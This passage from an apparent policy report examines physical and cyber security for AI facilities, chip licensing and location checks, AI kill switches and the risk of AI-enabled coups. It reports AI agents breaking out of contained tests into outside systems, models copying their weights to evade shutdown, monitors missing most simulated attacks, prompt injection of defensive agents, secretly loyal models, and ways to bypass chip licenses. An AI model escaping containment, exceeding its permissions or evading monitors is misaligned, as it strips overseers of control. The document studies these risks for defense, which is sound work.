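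Even a correct detection may not justify force. The sensors at Y-12 detected the peace activists in 2012, and a gun that fired automatically at anyone who crossed the fence would have killed them. Most drones over sensitive sites are probably harmless too. Ernst cites more than 13,000 unauthorized flights at power generation facilities in 2024, and very few of those can have been attacks.

False alarms also make guards complacent, as they did at Y-12. Yadav and colleagues add that plants sometimes switch off the sensor responsible until someone repairs it. Software that reduces false alarms is valuable even if it never controls a weapon. If it cut ten false alarms a day to one, guards would have much more reason to take the next alarm seriously.

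### Who may disable a drone

The owner of an American data center may not shoot down a drone or jam it. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a serious crime. Jamming violates a separate ban on interfering with radio signals.

Until recently, only federal agencies had explicit authority to disable drones, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*. Congress expanded this authority in the Safer Skies Act, part of the defense authorization act for 2026. State, local and tribal police may now act against a drone that poses a credible threat to people or to certain places, including critical infrastructure, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense*. They must report serious interventions to the US attorney general and the homeland security secretary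 within 48 hours, according to *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*, a summary by the law firm Woods Rogers.

Police will rarely be close enough to use this power. A drone that a site's radar detects 3 kilometers away arrives in under two minutes if it flies at 100 kilometers per hour. The new law therefore mainly helps sites that already have trained officers and equipment in place.

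The law is unclear even on detecting drones. Ernst says private owners may detect them, but according to the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, owners lack clear authority to "independently detect, track, and mitigate" them. The two probably differ because legality depends on the detection method. Cameras and radar only observe the sky, while some receivers read a drone's communications, which may break surveillance laws.

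That bill would give owners of critical infrastructure their own authority, as would the U.S. Congress's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), which a member of the House introduced in June. Neither bill appears to have become law. Federal regulators have also proposed letting owners apply for flight restrictions over their sites. These restrictions would make it easier to tell a suspicious drone from a legal one, though an attacker would ignore them.

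Rick Larsen, a Democratic congressman quoted by Unmanned Airspace, objected that the Safer Skies Act reduced the aviation regulator's role and spread risky technology with "lax safety guardrails". If thousands of companies could jam signals, some would eventually disrupt an ambulance helicopter or a neighbor's network.

Nuclear weapons sites have for years had much more freedom to act against drones. They may take control of, confiscate or destroy a threatening drone, according to NNSA's *Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021). The 2026 defense act also contains a section on such powers and requires the Energy and Transportation departments to write rules for it, according to the trade site DRONELIFE.

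### Who may use armed force

Private guards may carry guns if they meet their state's licensing rules. In most states they may use deadly force only to protect themselves or others from death or serious injury. They normally could not use it just to stop a thief from walking out with a drive full of model weights, however valuable the weights are. Federal rules let guards at nuclear weapons sites use deadly force, as a last resort, to prevent the theft of a weapon or bomb material.

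Federal law bars private owners from having machine guns made after 1986. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exempt certain nuclear sites from such limits, but no comparable arrangement exists for data centers. In 2026 the NRC dropped a plan to extend the exemption to spent-fuel storage through a general rule, though it said it could still grant exemptions case by case, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026).

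A private owner who installed a fully autonomous gun would also face old law on traps. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against the owners of an empty farmhouse who had rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. The shotgun had wounded a trespasser in the leg. The court reasoned that owners may not do through a device what they could not lawfully do in person. An autonomous gun can distinguish between targets better than a rigged shotgun, but it also fires without anyone there to judge the danger.

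Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets the US military's policy on autonomous weapons but does not bind private companies. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend a base or vehicle against fast or massed attacks, as long as they target objects such as missiles and drones and not people.

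### The case for autonomy

A fast response matters most on a network. If a thief is copying a 2-terabyte model over a 1.6-gigabit-per-second link and an AI agent cuts the connection after 5 seconds, the thief gets 1 gigabyte, or 0.05 percent of the model. If the connection stays open for the 10 minutes an analyst takes to read the alert, the thief gets 120 gigabytes, or 6 percent. Attackers now use AI too, so a defense that always waits for a person will fall further behind.

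Massed drones pose a similar problem. If twenty arrive within a minute and a guard takes five seconds to approve each shot, the guard can approve only twelve shots in that time. The guard could instead authorize the defense once, let the system choose which drones to shoot, and keep a button to stop it. A mistake might destroy a delivery drone, which is much easier to accept than shooting an employee.

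Machines also keep constant watch. Staffing one guard post day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before covering holidays and illness. A robot needs charging and repairs, but it doesn't get tired or start ignoring a fence alarm that often goes off by mistake. Remotely operated guns and robots keep guards away from gunfire.

Fewer guards means fewer potential insiders. If each guard has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of secretly helping an enemy, a force of 200 has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one such person, and a force of 40 has about a 4 percent chance. The technicians who maintain the robots also count as potential insiders, and one of them may be able to do more damage than any guard.

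The strongest argument for autonomous guns is that they would keep working without a connection to a guard. A remote gun must disable itself when it loses that connection, so an attacker can stop it from firing by cutting the link. Protected cables, several control rooms and some on-site guards reduce this weakness, but they also use up part of the savings. Remote guns are still probably the better choice, because the walls and remaining guards are still in place if a gun is disabled, and nobody can take back a wrongful shot.

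### Hijacked robots

A robot guard brings cameras, microphones, radios and motors inside the fence, so an attacker who takes it over can spy on the site while moving around it.

Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) collects the main documented cases of serious flaws in robots from Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer. In 2025 researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in the four-legged Go1. It let outsiders locate robots around the world, watch their live cameras, and control any robot whose owner had never changed the default password.

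A later flaw affected five other models, including Unitree's humanoid robots. An attacker within radio range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. At a security conference in Shanghai, hackers showed that such an attack could reach even robots that weren't in use. Other researchers found that the humanoid G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. If such a robot patrolled a data center, its data could reveal the floor plan to a foreign state.

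Researchers have also steered self-driving and drone software by placing misleading text in view of its cameras, without breaking into the software. A security robot that relies on a similar model might misjudge an intruder carrying a sign with such text.

Recorded Future sells security intelligence, so it benefits when customers worry about robots. Most of its cases are demonstrations by researchers rather than attacks on guarded sites, and the flaws are specific to particular models. But the Unitree cases show that a robot can be sold without basic protections. Recorded Future advises owners to keep robots on a separate network, watch for data going abroad, reject products with built-in shared keys and rehearse removing every robot at short notice.

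Many commercial robots fall short of the Energy Department's standard for remotely operated guns, which calls for resistance to jamming and takeover and advises buyers to check circuits and software for malicious parts. That standard would be a good starting point for an owner who wants an armed or physically powerful robot.

### Identical machines fail together

A single flaw can disable every robot of the same model at once, while human guards differ from each other and are less likely to fail together. Suppose a site has 40 human guards, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being unable to work on a given night. The chance that five or more are missing is less than one in 10,000. If the site instead has 40 identical robots and a 1 percent chance that a shared flaw disables all of them that night, the average number missing is the same, but the site is much more likely to lose five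 or more.

Security software has already caused a widespread failure without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The software had deep access to each computer in order to protect it, and the same faulty file reached them all within a short time.

Owners can update a few robots first and wait before updating the rest. They can also use two suppliers and keep enough human guards to hold the site while the robots are out of action. Keeping those guards conflicts with the reason many owners buy robots, which is to employ fewer guards. But human guards can also refuse an unlawful order, while a robot force may obey whoever controls it.

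### AI defenders as insiders

To protect a network, an AI agent must be able to read records from nearly every system and disconnect nearly any machine. Few employees have such broad access. An attacker who corrupts the agent, perhaps by hiding instructions in the data it reads, could use it to open a path for theft or lock out human defenders.

The agent may also exceed its instructions without an attacker causing it to. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during security tests that the companies had meant to keep contained. OpenAI later paused some of its training and testing while it improved its safeguards. These agents were doing offensive exercises, so the incidents are not direct evidence of how a defensive agent would behave. But a defensive agent also has hacking tools and a broad goal, and it might try to stop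 a theft by breaking into the server an attacker is using, which could be a hijacked server that belongs to a hospital.

Owners can guard against misbehaving AI agents by adapting the protections that nuclear sites use against insiders. They can test an agent extensively before giving it access, though behaving well in a test doesn't guarantee that it will do so afterward. They can adapt the two-person rule by requiring a person to approve any drastic action, such as deleting data or shutting down cooling. A second AI system can check the first, but it should come from a different developer, because two copies of the same model may share the same flaw.

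The owner can give a cyber defense agent narrow, temporary permissions. It might be allowed to isolate a machine for 30 minutes, after which the machine reconnects unless a person extends the isolation. The agent doesn't need to read model weights to detect that someone is copying them, and it should never be able to edit the records of its own actions. The owner also needs a way to switch the agent off without going through the network it controls.

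## How a facility can be stopped or steered from afar

"Remote control" can mean four different powers, and a company or government may hold one of them over a facility without holding the rest.

| Power | What its holder can do | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | See where the machines are, how hard they are working or which software they started with | Owner, cloud operator, a chip or tool maker that collects status data, a government that demands reports |
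| Stopping | Halt a chip, a machine or the whole site | Owner, cloud operator, a maker that built in a remote disable |
| Refusing | Withhold updates, spare parts, licenses or access to computing power | Cloud operator, chip maker, tool maker, a government that gives them orders |
| Commanding | Start a new job, load different software, change what a factory makes | Owner, cloud operator, anyone else who manages the site's software |

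Sending a stop command and refusing to supply what a facility needs differ mostly in speed. A stop command works in seconds, while a factory that can't get spare parts keeps running until something breaks. Expiring licenses, the main proposal for AI chips, combine the two methods, because the controller stops a chip by not renewing its permission to run.

Governments usually act through companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, a US rule issued in November 2026 will require overseas data centers that use American technology to restrict remote access for companies based in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The rule gives the US government no connection to any chip, so the operators have to turn the customers away themselves.

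Commanding a facility is the most dangerous of these powers, because whoever can do it can put the facility to new uses. Someone who can only stop a data center can cost its owner money and cut off the people who rely on it.

Even stopping a site with heavy machinery requires some care. A sudden loss of power at a chip factory could ruin thousands of half-finished chips, so a remote signal should start an orderly shutdown that local equipment carries out.

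### How a license could stop a chip

A chip that needs permission to run would work in four steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key. The chip can sign messages with this key, which proves which chip sent them.
2. Each time the chip starts, it checks that the maker has signed its firmware, and it won't run anything else. Without this check, an owner could install firmware that ignores licenses.
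3. The controller sends a signed license that allows the chip a certain amount of work. The chip checks the signature and counts the work it does.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip looks in its memory for another license. If it finds none, it halts or continues at reduced speed.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares these licenses to temporary passwords. Researchers call the scheme offline licensing because the chip needs no live connection and someone can bring in the next license on a drive.

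*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version meant to be ready within a year, ideally as a firmware update for chips customers already own. It relies on chips' ability to count their own clock cycles. A chip probably has several clocks, and comparing them could reveal that someone had tampered with one.

The allowance is measured in work rather than calendar time, so a license for 30 days of full-time work lasts 60 days on a chip that runs half the time. An expiry date would be more predictable, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

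The controller also has to choose how long licenses last. Longer licenses let the site keep running through longer losses of contact, but they also delay a shutdown. If each license lasts 30 days and the chips receive a fresh one every day, the site can lose contact with the controller for 29 days without any effect, and the controller would have to wait about that long to stop it. With one-hour licenses, the controller could stop the site within the hour, but so could a failure of the licensing computers. A separate stop command would be faster than waiting for licenses to expire, but the owner could block it by unplugging a cable, so a controller who doesn't trust the owner would want both licenses and a stop command.

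Licenses work well against ordinary theft and smuggling, because a stolen chip becomes useless once its allowance runs out. A skilled attacker might use a firmware flaw to skip the license check, reinstall older firmware that lacks the check, or open the chip and reset the counter. Opening a chip unlocks only that chip, but a firmware flaw could unlock every chip of the same model. Theft of the controller's signing key would be worse, because the thief could issue valid licenses to anyone.

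Better physical protection would help against people who own the chips and have months to work on them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor attached to the AI chip, with an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They also point out that inspectors who can enter a data center and count the chips can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

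### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is a weaker measure that only gives the power to observe. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

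maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets a response within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a chip's response but can't make the chip appear closer than it is. A late response is much weaker evidence of distance, because a busy network also causes delays.

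A smuggler who extracted the secret key could put it in another machine in Singapore, which would then respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The regulator would then know only that the chip had stopped responding, which also happens when chips break or sit in storage, and would have to send someone to look. The check also doesn't reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet would not cause any failed checks, so the US government needed a separate rule on remote access.

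Manufacturers could add this check to advanced chips with a firmware update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that the best approach combines such checks with physical inspections. This combination would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But CSET also found significant shortcomings, which it thinks the debate has mostly neglected.

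A chip that fails a location check keeps running unless an exporter, regulator or inspector acts on the result. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes building enforcement into the hardware, so that location checks could be used to restrict a chip outside its permitted region automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how whoever runs the landmark servers could abuse such a mechanism. If a chip restricts itself whenever it can't confirm its location, the operator can shut it down by keeping the servers from answering. Hiding each chip's identity from the servers would make it harder to single one out, but the operator could still stop the servers from answering any chip.

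### ASML's machines in Taiwan

The dispute over remote shutdown in the chip industry became public in May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said both companies could disable the most advanced chip-printing machines. US officials had privately asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen to the machines in an invasion, and ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could shut them down remotely.

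TechCentral, which published the full Bloomberg report, adds that the function is part of the machines' regular servicing and updates. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN the year before that an invasion would make the company's factory "non-operable", but he may have been thinking of lost supplies and absent engineers. The function does not appear to have been demonstrated publicly.

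ASML's remote shutdown command, if it exists, would work only while the machines can still receive it, and an invading army could cut the cables. ASML's power to refuse service is harder to get around because, according to the same sources, the machines quickly stop working without its spare parts. China would want to run a captured factory for years, so the lack of parts would probably matter more than the shutdown command, which would mainly deny China the first weeks of production.

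The Dutch government already bars ASML from selling these machines to China, so it could plausibly also order the company to use the function, perhaps under American pressure. An intruder in ASML's service network might be able to use it too. By 2024 ASML had shipped more than 200 of the machines to customers outside China, and TSMC had bought the most. If one command channel reached many of them, hijacking it in peacetime could stop much of the world's advanced chip production without military force.

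### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the argument is mainly about smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow and denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken export rules.

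The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in May 2025, would require a way to detect such diversion. The original bill left room for stronger measures, including remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. But the methods named in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) only allow observation: regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks through a landmark server. The Commerce Department could also accept other methods.

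The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. It gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits. This is a weakness because a smuggler who knows the inspection date can borrow chips to fill the empty racks.

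The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

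Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30 the company began requiring specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software uses status data and communication delays to estimate where chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not said what happens to customers who refuse.

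In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, and the Senate's version already included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating revised language and that House leaders of both parties wanted chip restrictions in the final bill. The head of one advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the proposed chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

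### China, Nvidia and the kill switch

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that the regulator wanted to know whether the chip had a backdoor. According to a press report copied on the site aggregoctt, the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator does not appear to have published technical evidence. American experts had proposed such functions, but that doesn't mean Nvidia built them.

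Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain such functions and opposes American proposals to require them. Its author, chief security officer David Reber Jr., wrote that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers and a single point of failure in chips that run hospital scanners and air traffic radar. He accepts features like a phone's remote wipe because they are optional software that the user controls. He argued that a kill switch in the hardware would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and that customers who knew about it would trust American technology less.

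Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to decrypt messages. The best known of its serious flaws, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. This flaw is better evidence that owners can evade a built-in control than that outsiders can hijack one.

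Supporters of hardware controls reply that they want something narrower than Reber describes. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks protect customers' privacy and don't enable government surveillance. It adds that the checks would help American companies, because officials who can't track chips must either block more exports or tolerate more smuggling. An intruder who took over a simple location check would learn where some chips were but couldn't turn them off.

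This reply works well for location checks but less well for licenses, which do create a way to stop chips. A public licensing system would not be secret, so Reber's objection to secret backdoors doesn't apply to it. His objection to permanent flaws still applies, because nobody can repair a mistake in the circuits of an installed chip. Engineers could put most of the license check in firmware, which the maker can fix. But anyone able to sign new firmware could then change or remove the check, so the system would be only as secure as the signing key.

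Nvidia already has some of this power, since its customers rely on it for firmware and an update could in principle disable their chips. Customers can decline an update or test it on a few machines first, but they couldn't stop a license from expiring.

Nvidia's position has also shifted since 2025. The new requirement to run Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict the company's denial, because users know about the software and it doesn't stop chips. But Reber defended optional tools that users control, and Fleet Intelligence is no longer that kind of tool for the overseas companies that must now run it.

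### Why an AI system has no single plug

Stopping an advanced AI system is harder than shutting down a building. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a debate that followed warnings from several Anthropic researchers in September 2026 that AI acting outside human control could destroy humanity. Companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs on many computers at once.

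A company may run copies of the same model in data centers on several continents. Cloud services also move work to other sites automatically when one fails, so a dangerous system could stay online after someone cuts the power to one building. If the system has copied its weights elsewhere, shutting down every official site would still leave those copies running.

OpenAI revised its emergency procedures after its agents escaped their controls in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company also wants to make some shutdowns fully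 automatic.

Responding within thirty minutes should be fast enough to stop a model from copying itself out of a site with a strict outbound limit. Over a 1.6-gigabit-per-second link, however, 18 percent of a 2-terabyte model could leave in that time.

A switch helps only if someone can tell when to press it. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of them every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time, so its average catch rate was between 23 and 47 percent. The attacks were designed for the test, so these figures may not apply to ordinary misbehavior. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed.

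Salesforce, a business software company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a customer's entire account. It blocks the credentials an agent needs, and Salesforce says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true inside systems that check those credentials, but the switch wouldn't stop an agent that had found another way in or moved to a computer outside the customer's control.

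Chips that need a license to operate would address this problem more directly, because every copy of a model needs chips wherever it runs. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such a license in 2024. The think tank acknowledged that existing technology would have to become harder to circumvent, and that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips.

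The coordination would have to be nearly complete. If the world had 10 million AI chips and 99 percent of them needed licenses, the remaining 100,000 could still run 6,250 copies of a model that needs 16 chips. Most chips now in use have no licensing mechanism, and any country that makes its own chips could leave it out.

### Remote control or isolation

Thieves and saboteurs can attack any channel that gives a legitimate controller access to a facility. They can steal the controller's credentials, bribe an employee or look for a flaw in the software that receives commands. Encryption and signatures make this harder, but they don't stop an attacker who has the controller's key.

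The channel can still be worth having if it can stop the facility but do nothing else. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of an emergency in which a working remote stop would prevent $100 billion of harm, and the stop works half the time. It then prevents $50 million of harm a year on average. If intruders have a 2 percent chance each year of hijacking it and shutting the site for half a month, and a month's outage costs $100 million, hijackings cost $1 million a year on average.

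Suppose the same channel can also carry new commands, and one hijacking in ten leads to the $100 billion disaster. The average yearly cost then rises by $200 million, and the channel does more harm than good. These numbers are all invented, and the first probability is especially hard to know, but the example shows why an owner should keep the stop signal separate from the tools for managing the site.

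Engineers can build that separation into the hardware. A stop signal could pass through a one-way data diode to a simple circuit that recognizes a single signed message. Nobody could use that circuit to copy data out or load software. An intruder with the signing key could still stop the site, and an owner who wanted to ignore the controller could disconnect the wire.

A fully air-gapped site, like the one in the SL5 standard, can't receive remote commands from a foreign intruder or from its own headquarters. Offline licenses would preserve some outside control, because a courier could deliver each batch and the controller could stop the site by withholding the next one. This is slow, and every delivery gives someone a chance to smuggle in something else.

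In an emergency, an isolated site therefore depends on the people inside it. Headquarters can call the guard desk and order a shutdown, but someone there has to agree to act and know which switches to use. Staff need a code word or a second way to confirm the order, because the caller could be an impostor, particularly now that AI can imitate voices. Headquarters also has to trust what the staff report, and an AI system they supervise may have deceived them. If the staff refuse to shut down the site, the only remaining options are to cut its power from outside or send in the police.

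## The danger of a single controller, and ways to divide control

Staff at an isolated site can refuse orders from headquarters, which is a problem when the site must be shut down in an emergency but also protects against illegal orders. Automation removes both effects, because whoever can command the facility no longer has to persuade anyone to carry out the order.

### How a few people could seize power

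In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, leak plans or go on strike.

Whether a military coup succeeds depends largely on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army has already joined them. If nobody objects, even soldiers who dislike the new leader go along. This rarely works in a mature democracy, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too.

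Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. One is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader, which could happen without anyone plotting it. In a crisis, an army might rush to buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority when they conflict.

Another danger is that the head of an AI company could order the AI systems that do its research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until one of them ended up in military equipment. Davidson thinks 10 percent of the machines could be enough for the plotter if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

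The third is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy. A company may have good safety reasons to keep such abilities from the public, but its executives could exempt themselves from the restrictions. They could then use this AI to hide a loyalty so well that outside auditors could not find it.

All of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025. The first two routes also require governments or armies to use such AI widely.

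### A facility with nobody to refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that police and soldiers can restrain a government by refusing particular orders or by standing aside while others overthrow it. Replacing a facility's staff with robots that do whatever they are programmed to do removes the same restraints on a smaller scale. A human technician can refuse to load a model with its safeguards removed, and a human guard can let inspectors in against the owner's wishes.

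If each employee has a 2 percent chance of refusing or reporting a seriously illegal order, the chance that at least one of 200 employees does so is about 98 percent. With five employees, it is about 10 percent. The real difference may be smaller, because people who work together often follow one another in keeping quiet. Reducing staff to lower the risk of a spy also makes a whistleblower less likely.

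The danger is greatest where machines also do the manufacturing. Building a private army today takes many people and a long time, so others would notice. Forethought imagines a company that runs a huge number of automated factories. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones instead of their usual products. Outside observers would see much the same trucks and power lines as before, though deliveries of explosives might attract attention. Forethought therefore wants governments to oversee factories based on what they could quickly make, whatever their stated purpose.

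*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether an automated weapon system can leave room for people to disobey, and questions whether anyone should build a system that is too dangerous to allow disobedience. A factory owner could ask the same questions about an automated factory before removing the last people from it.

### Doubts about the argument

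Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he calls "very made up". He reasons roughly that a leader would have to decide to try something egregious and then succeed. If each step had a 40 percent chance, the combined chance would be 16 percent. He adds that the figure should perhaps be higher, since a coup could come through either a company or the government.

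Davidson also raises a good technical objection to his own scenario. A real army would use hundreds of different AI systems rather than identical robots running one model, and military reviewers who already worry about foreign spies would examine them. A secretly loyal model would have to pass its loyalty to all these systems unnoticed, and Davidson doesn't know whether that is possible. Forethought replies in part that hurried designers may reuse the same software, so a few flaws could give an attacker access to many systems. A single facility is an easier target than an army because one operator's software may run its cameras, doors and robots, but someone who took over a facility would still be far from controlling a country.

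*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not enough to show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Forethought argues that they could fail because courts, elections and strikes depend on people, whom a leader could replace or ignore. This argument is convincing only if automation goes very far, because people outside a facility can still halt it as long as it needs spare parts, electricity and visiting technicians.

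Rivals may also catch up too quickly for anyone to keep exclusive access. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts this but warns that once such abilities spread, a smaller group could disrupt important systems at a critical moment.

In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, one commenter warns that leaders who fear a coup may make matters worse by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Another argues that a human takeover might be the better outcome if it prevented an AI takeover and were only a tenth as bad. A reply points out that coup leaders would have to trust their AI systems, since most people would oppose the plan and couldn't be asked to check them. An attempted coup would therefore give a disloyal AI its best opportunity.

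### Three ways sole control can fail

The most obvious danger of a single controller is that it could abuse its power, but having a single controller is dangerous even if nobody wants to take over a country.

Someone may also steal the controller's key or force the controller to use it. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites. They issued themselves a certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. A tamper-resistant device can stop a thief from copying a key, but someone can still threaten the person who uses the key.

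Finally, the controller may fail, which would stop everything that depends on it. In May 2019 a certificate that Mozilla used to approve extensions for its Firefox browser expired, and extensions stopped working for users around the world, though nobody had attacked Mozilla. A death, a bankruptcy or a broken connection could likewise stop a facility that needs its controller's approval to run. A network of restricted factories under one design authority would be exposed to all three failures.

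Simple remedies for one failure tend to worsen another. Spare copies of a key protect against its loss, but each copy is another that a thief could steal. A facility that keeps running when it loses contact with its controller can survive an outage, but an attacker can escape control by cutting the cable.

### Three keys out of five

Threshold authorization reduces all three risks at once. A command takes effect only if at least *k* of *n* keyholders approve it.

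In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret key among several people. It can use the fact that three points determine a parabola. If the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of five people holds one other point on the curve, any three of them can reconstruct the curve and find the key. Any two learn nothing about the key, because a parabola through their points could cross the axis at any height.

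The method is vulnerable when three people reconstruct the key, because the computer they use then has the whole key and could store a copy. Newer schemes avoid this by having each holder sign the command separately. Software combines three partial signatures into one that the facility accepts, so the whole key never has to exist in one place.

Suppose each of five keyholders has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when needed. If one of them is the sole controller, the risk of misuse is 5 percent and the risk of paralysis is 10 percent. If any three must agree, misuse requires at least three corrupt holders, and paralysis requires at least three unreachable ones:

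misuse = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

paralysis = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The three terms in each line cover the cases of exactly three, exactly four and all five holders. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three of the five holders.

| Approvals needed | Risk of misuse | Risk of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Sole controller | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
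| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring any three of five keyholders to act together makes both misuse and paralysis much less likely than with a sole controller. Giving each of the five a full copy of the key (the "1 of 5" row) nearly eliminates paralysis but makes misuse more than four times as likely as with a sole controller. Requiring all five nearly eliminates misuse but makes paralysis much more likely.

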